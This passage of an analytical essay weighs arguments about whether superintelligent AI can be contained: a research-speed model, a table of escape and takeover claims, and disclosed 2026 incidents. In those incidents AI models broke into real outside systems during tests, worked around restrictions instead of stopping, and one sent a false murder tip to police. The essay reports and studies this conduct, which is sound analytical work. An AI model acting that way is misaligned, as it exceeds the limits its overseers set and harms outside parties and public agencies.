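Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. When productive ideas are very rare, the ratio between them approaches 9. Since every test takes the same time whoever chooses it, the superintelligence makes progress at most nine times as fast. Physical experiments slow it down further. In a simulation where each physical test took a hundred times as long as a digital one, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time for physical testing, compared with 9.4 for digital testing. Luuk concludes that limiting what an AI can reach and do matters more than limiting how intelligent it is.

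Luuk's arithmetic is right, but the limit of nine comes from the values he chose. If ordinary researchers pick the best idea only 0.1% of the time, the limit is 900. The model also assumes that a test always takes the same resources, but a superintelligence might think of faster or more informative experiments. J. W. Campbell's calculation about a rocket to the Moon failed similarly, because he assumed an inefficient flight. Luuk concedes that his argument is weaker in purely digital domains, where tests are quick.

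### What would change the odds

Each claim lacks a number that its argument needs.

| Claim | Kind | Missing number | Evidence that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method can judge every program, so containment is impossible | Impossible in principle | Share of useful AI systems that a cautious checker could pass | Safety proofs for large systems in real use, or decades of failure to produce any |
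| Control would need a perpetual safety machine | Impossible in principle | Yearly chance of a failure nobody can repair | Rates of serious failure over several generations of AI |
| A superintelligence can escape by definition | True by definition | Size of the handicap that offsets its advantage | Contests between unequal systems with unequal resources |
| Self-maintaining machines will drift until people cannot live | Impossible in principle, over centuries | Speed of harmful drift compared with speed of correction | Long experiments with machines that repair and copy themselves |
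| Today's methods will fail at the first critical attempt | Impossible in practice | How much of what works on weak systems works on stronger ones | Predictions, published before each new model, of which methods will still work |
| There is a high risk of takeover by late 2029 | Forecast with a date | The probability that "high" stands for | Whether newer models game their grading more or less often |
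| Safety measures will keep pace | Control achievable in practice | Speed of improvement in AI compared with that in safety | A sudden jump in ability, or a long run without one |
| AI is easy to control because developers can inspect and adjust it | Control achievable, about 99% likely | How often training leaves bad behaviour that tests miss | Counts of such behaviour after release |
| Limits on access will hold back a superintelligence | Control achievable in practice | How efficiently people choose experiments now | Measured speed of AI-led research in laboratories |

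### The incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

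In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times covered the police case. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

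These incidents are strong evidence that present systems sometimes exceed the limits people set, and that their developers may take weeks to notice. They count against the view that control is easy, and a little against LeCun's expectation that safety measures will keep pace, since three leading companies had similar failures within months. The Great Simplification goes further and presents another case from 2026, in which many AI agents acted together without permission, as early evidence of systems evading oversight.

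These incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. A configuration mistake is a human error that engineers can fix, and in these cases people did find out, intervene and change their procedures. Similarly, when Langley's piloted aeroplane fell into the Potomac two months before the Wrights flew, people could learn a good deal about that machine from the failure but very little about whether aeroplanes were possible. A year without incidents would not prove much either, because a far more capable system might do things that no present model can.

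The incidents would be more informative if the total number of test runs were known. Four break-ins in a thousand runs would be a rate of 0.4%, and four in a million would be a thousand times lower. If companies published the number of runs and failures for each new model, outsiders could see whether the failure rate was falling as models became more capable.
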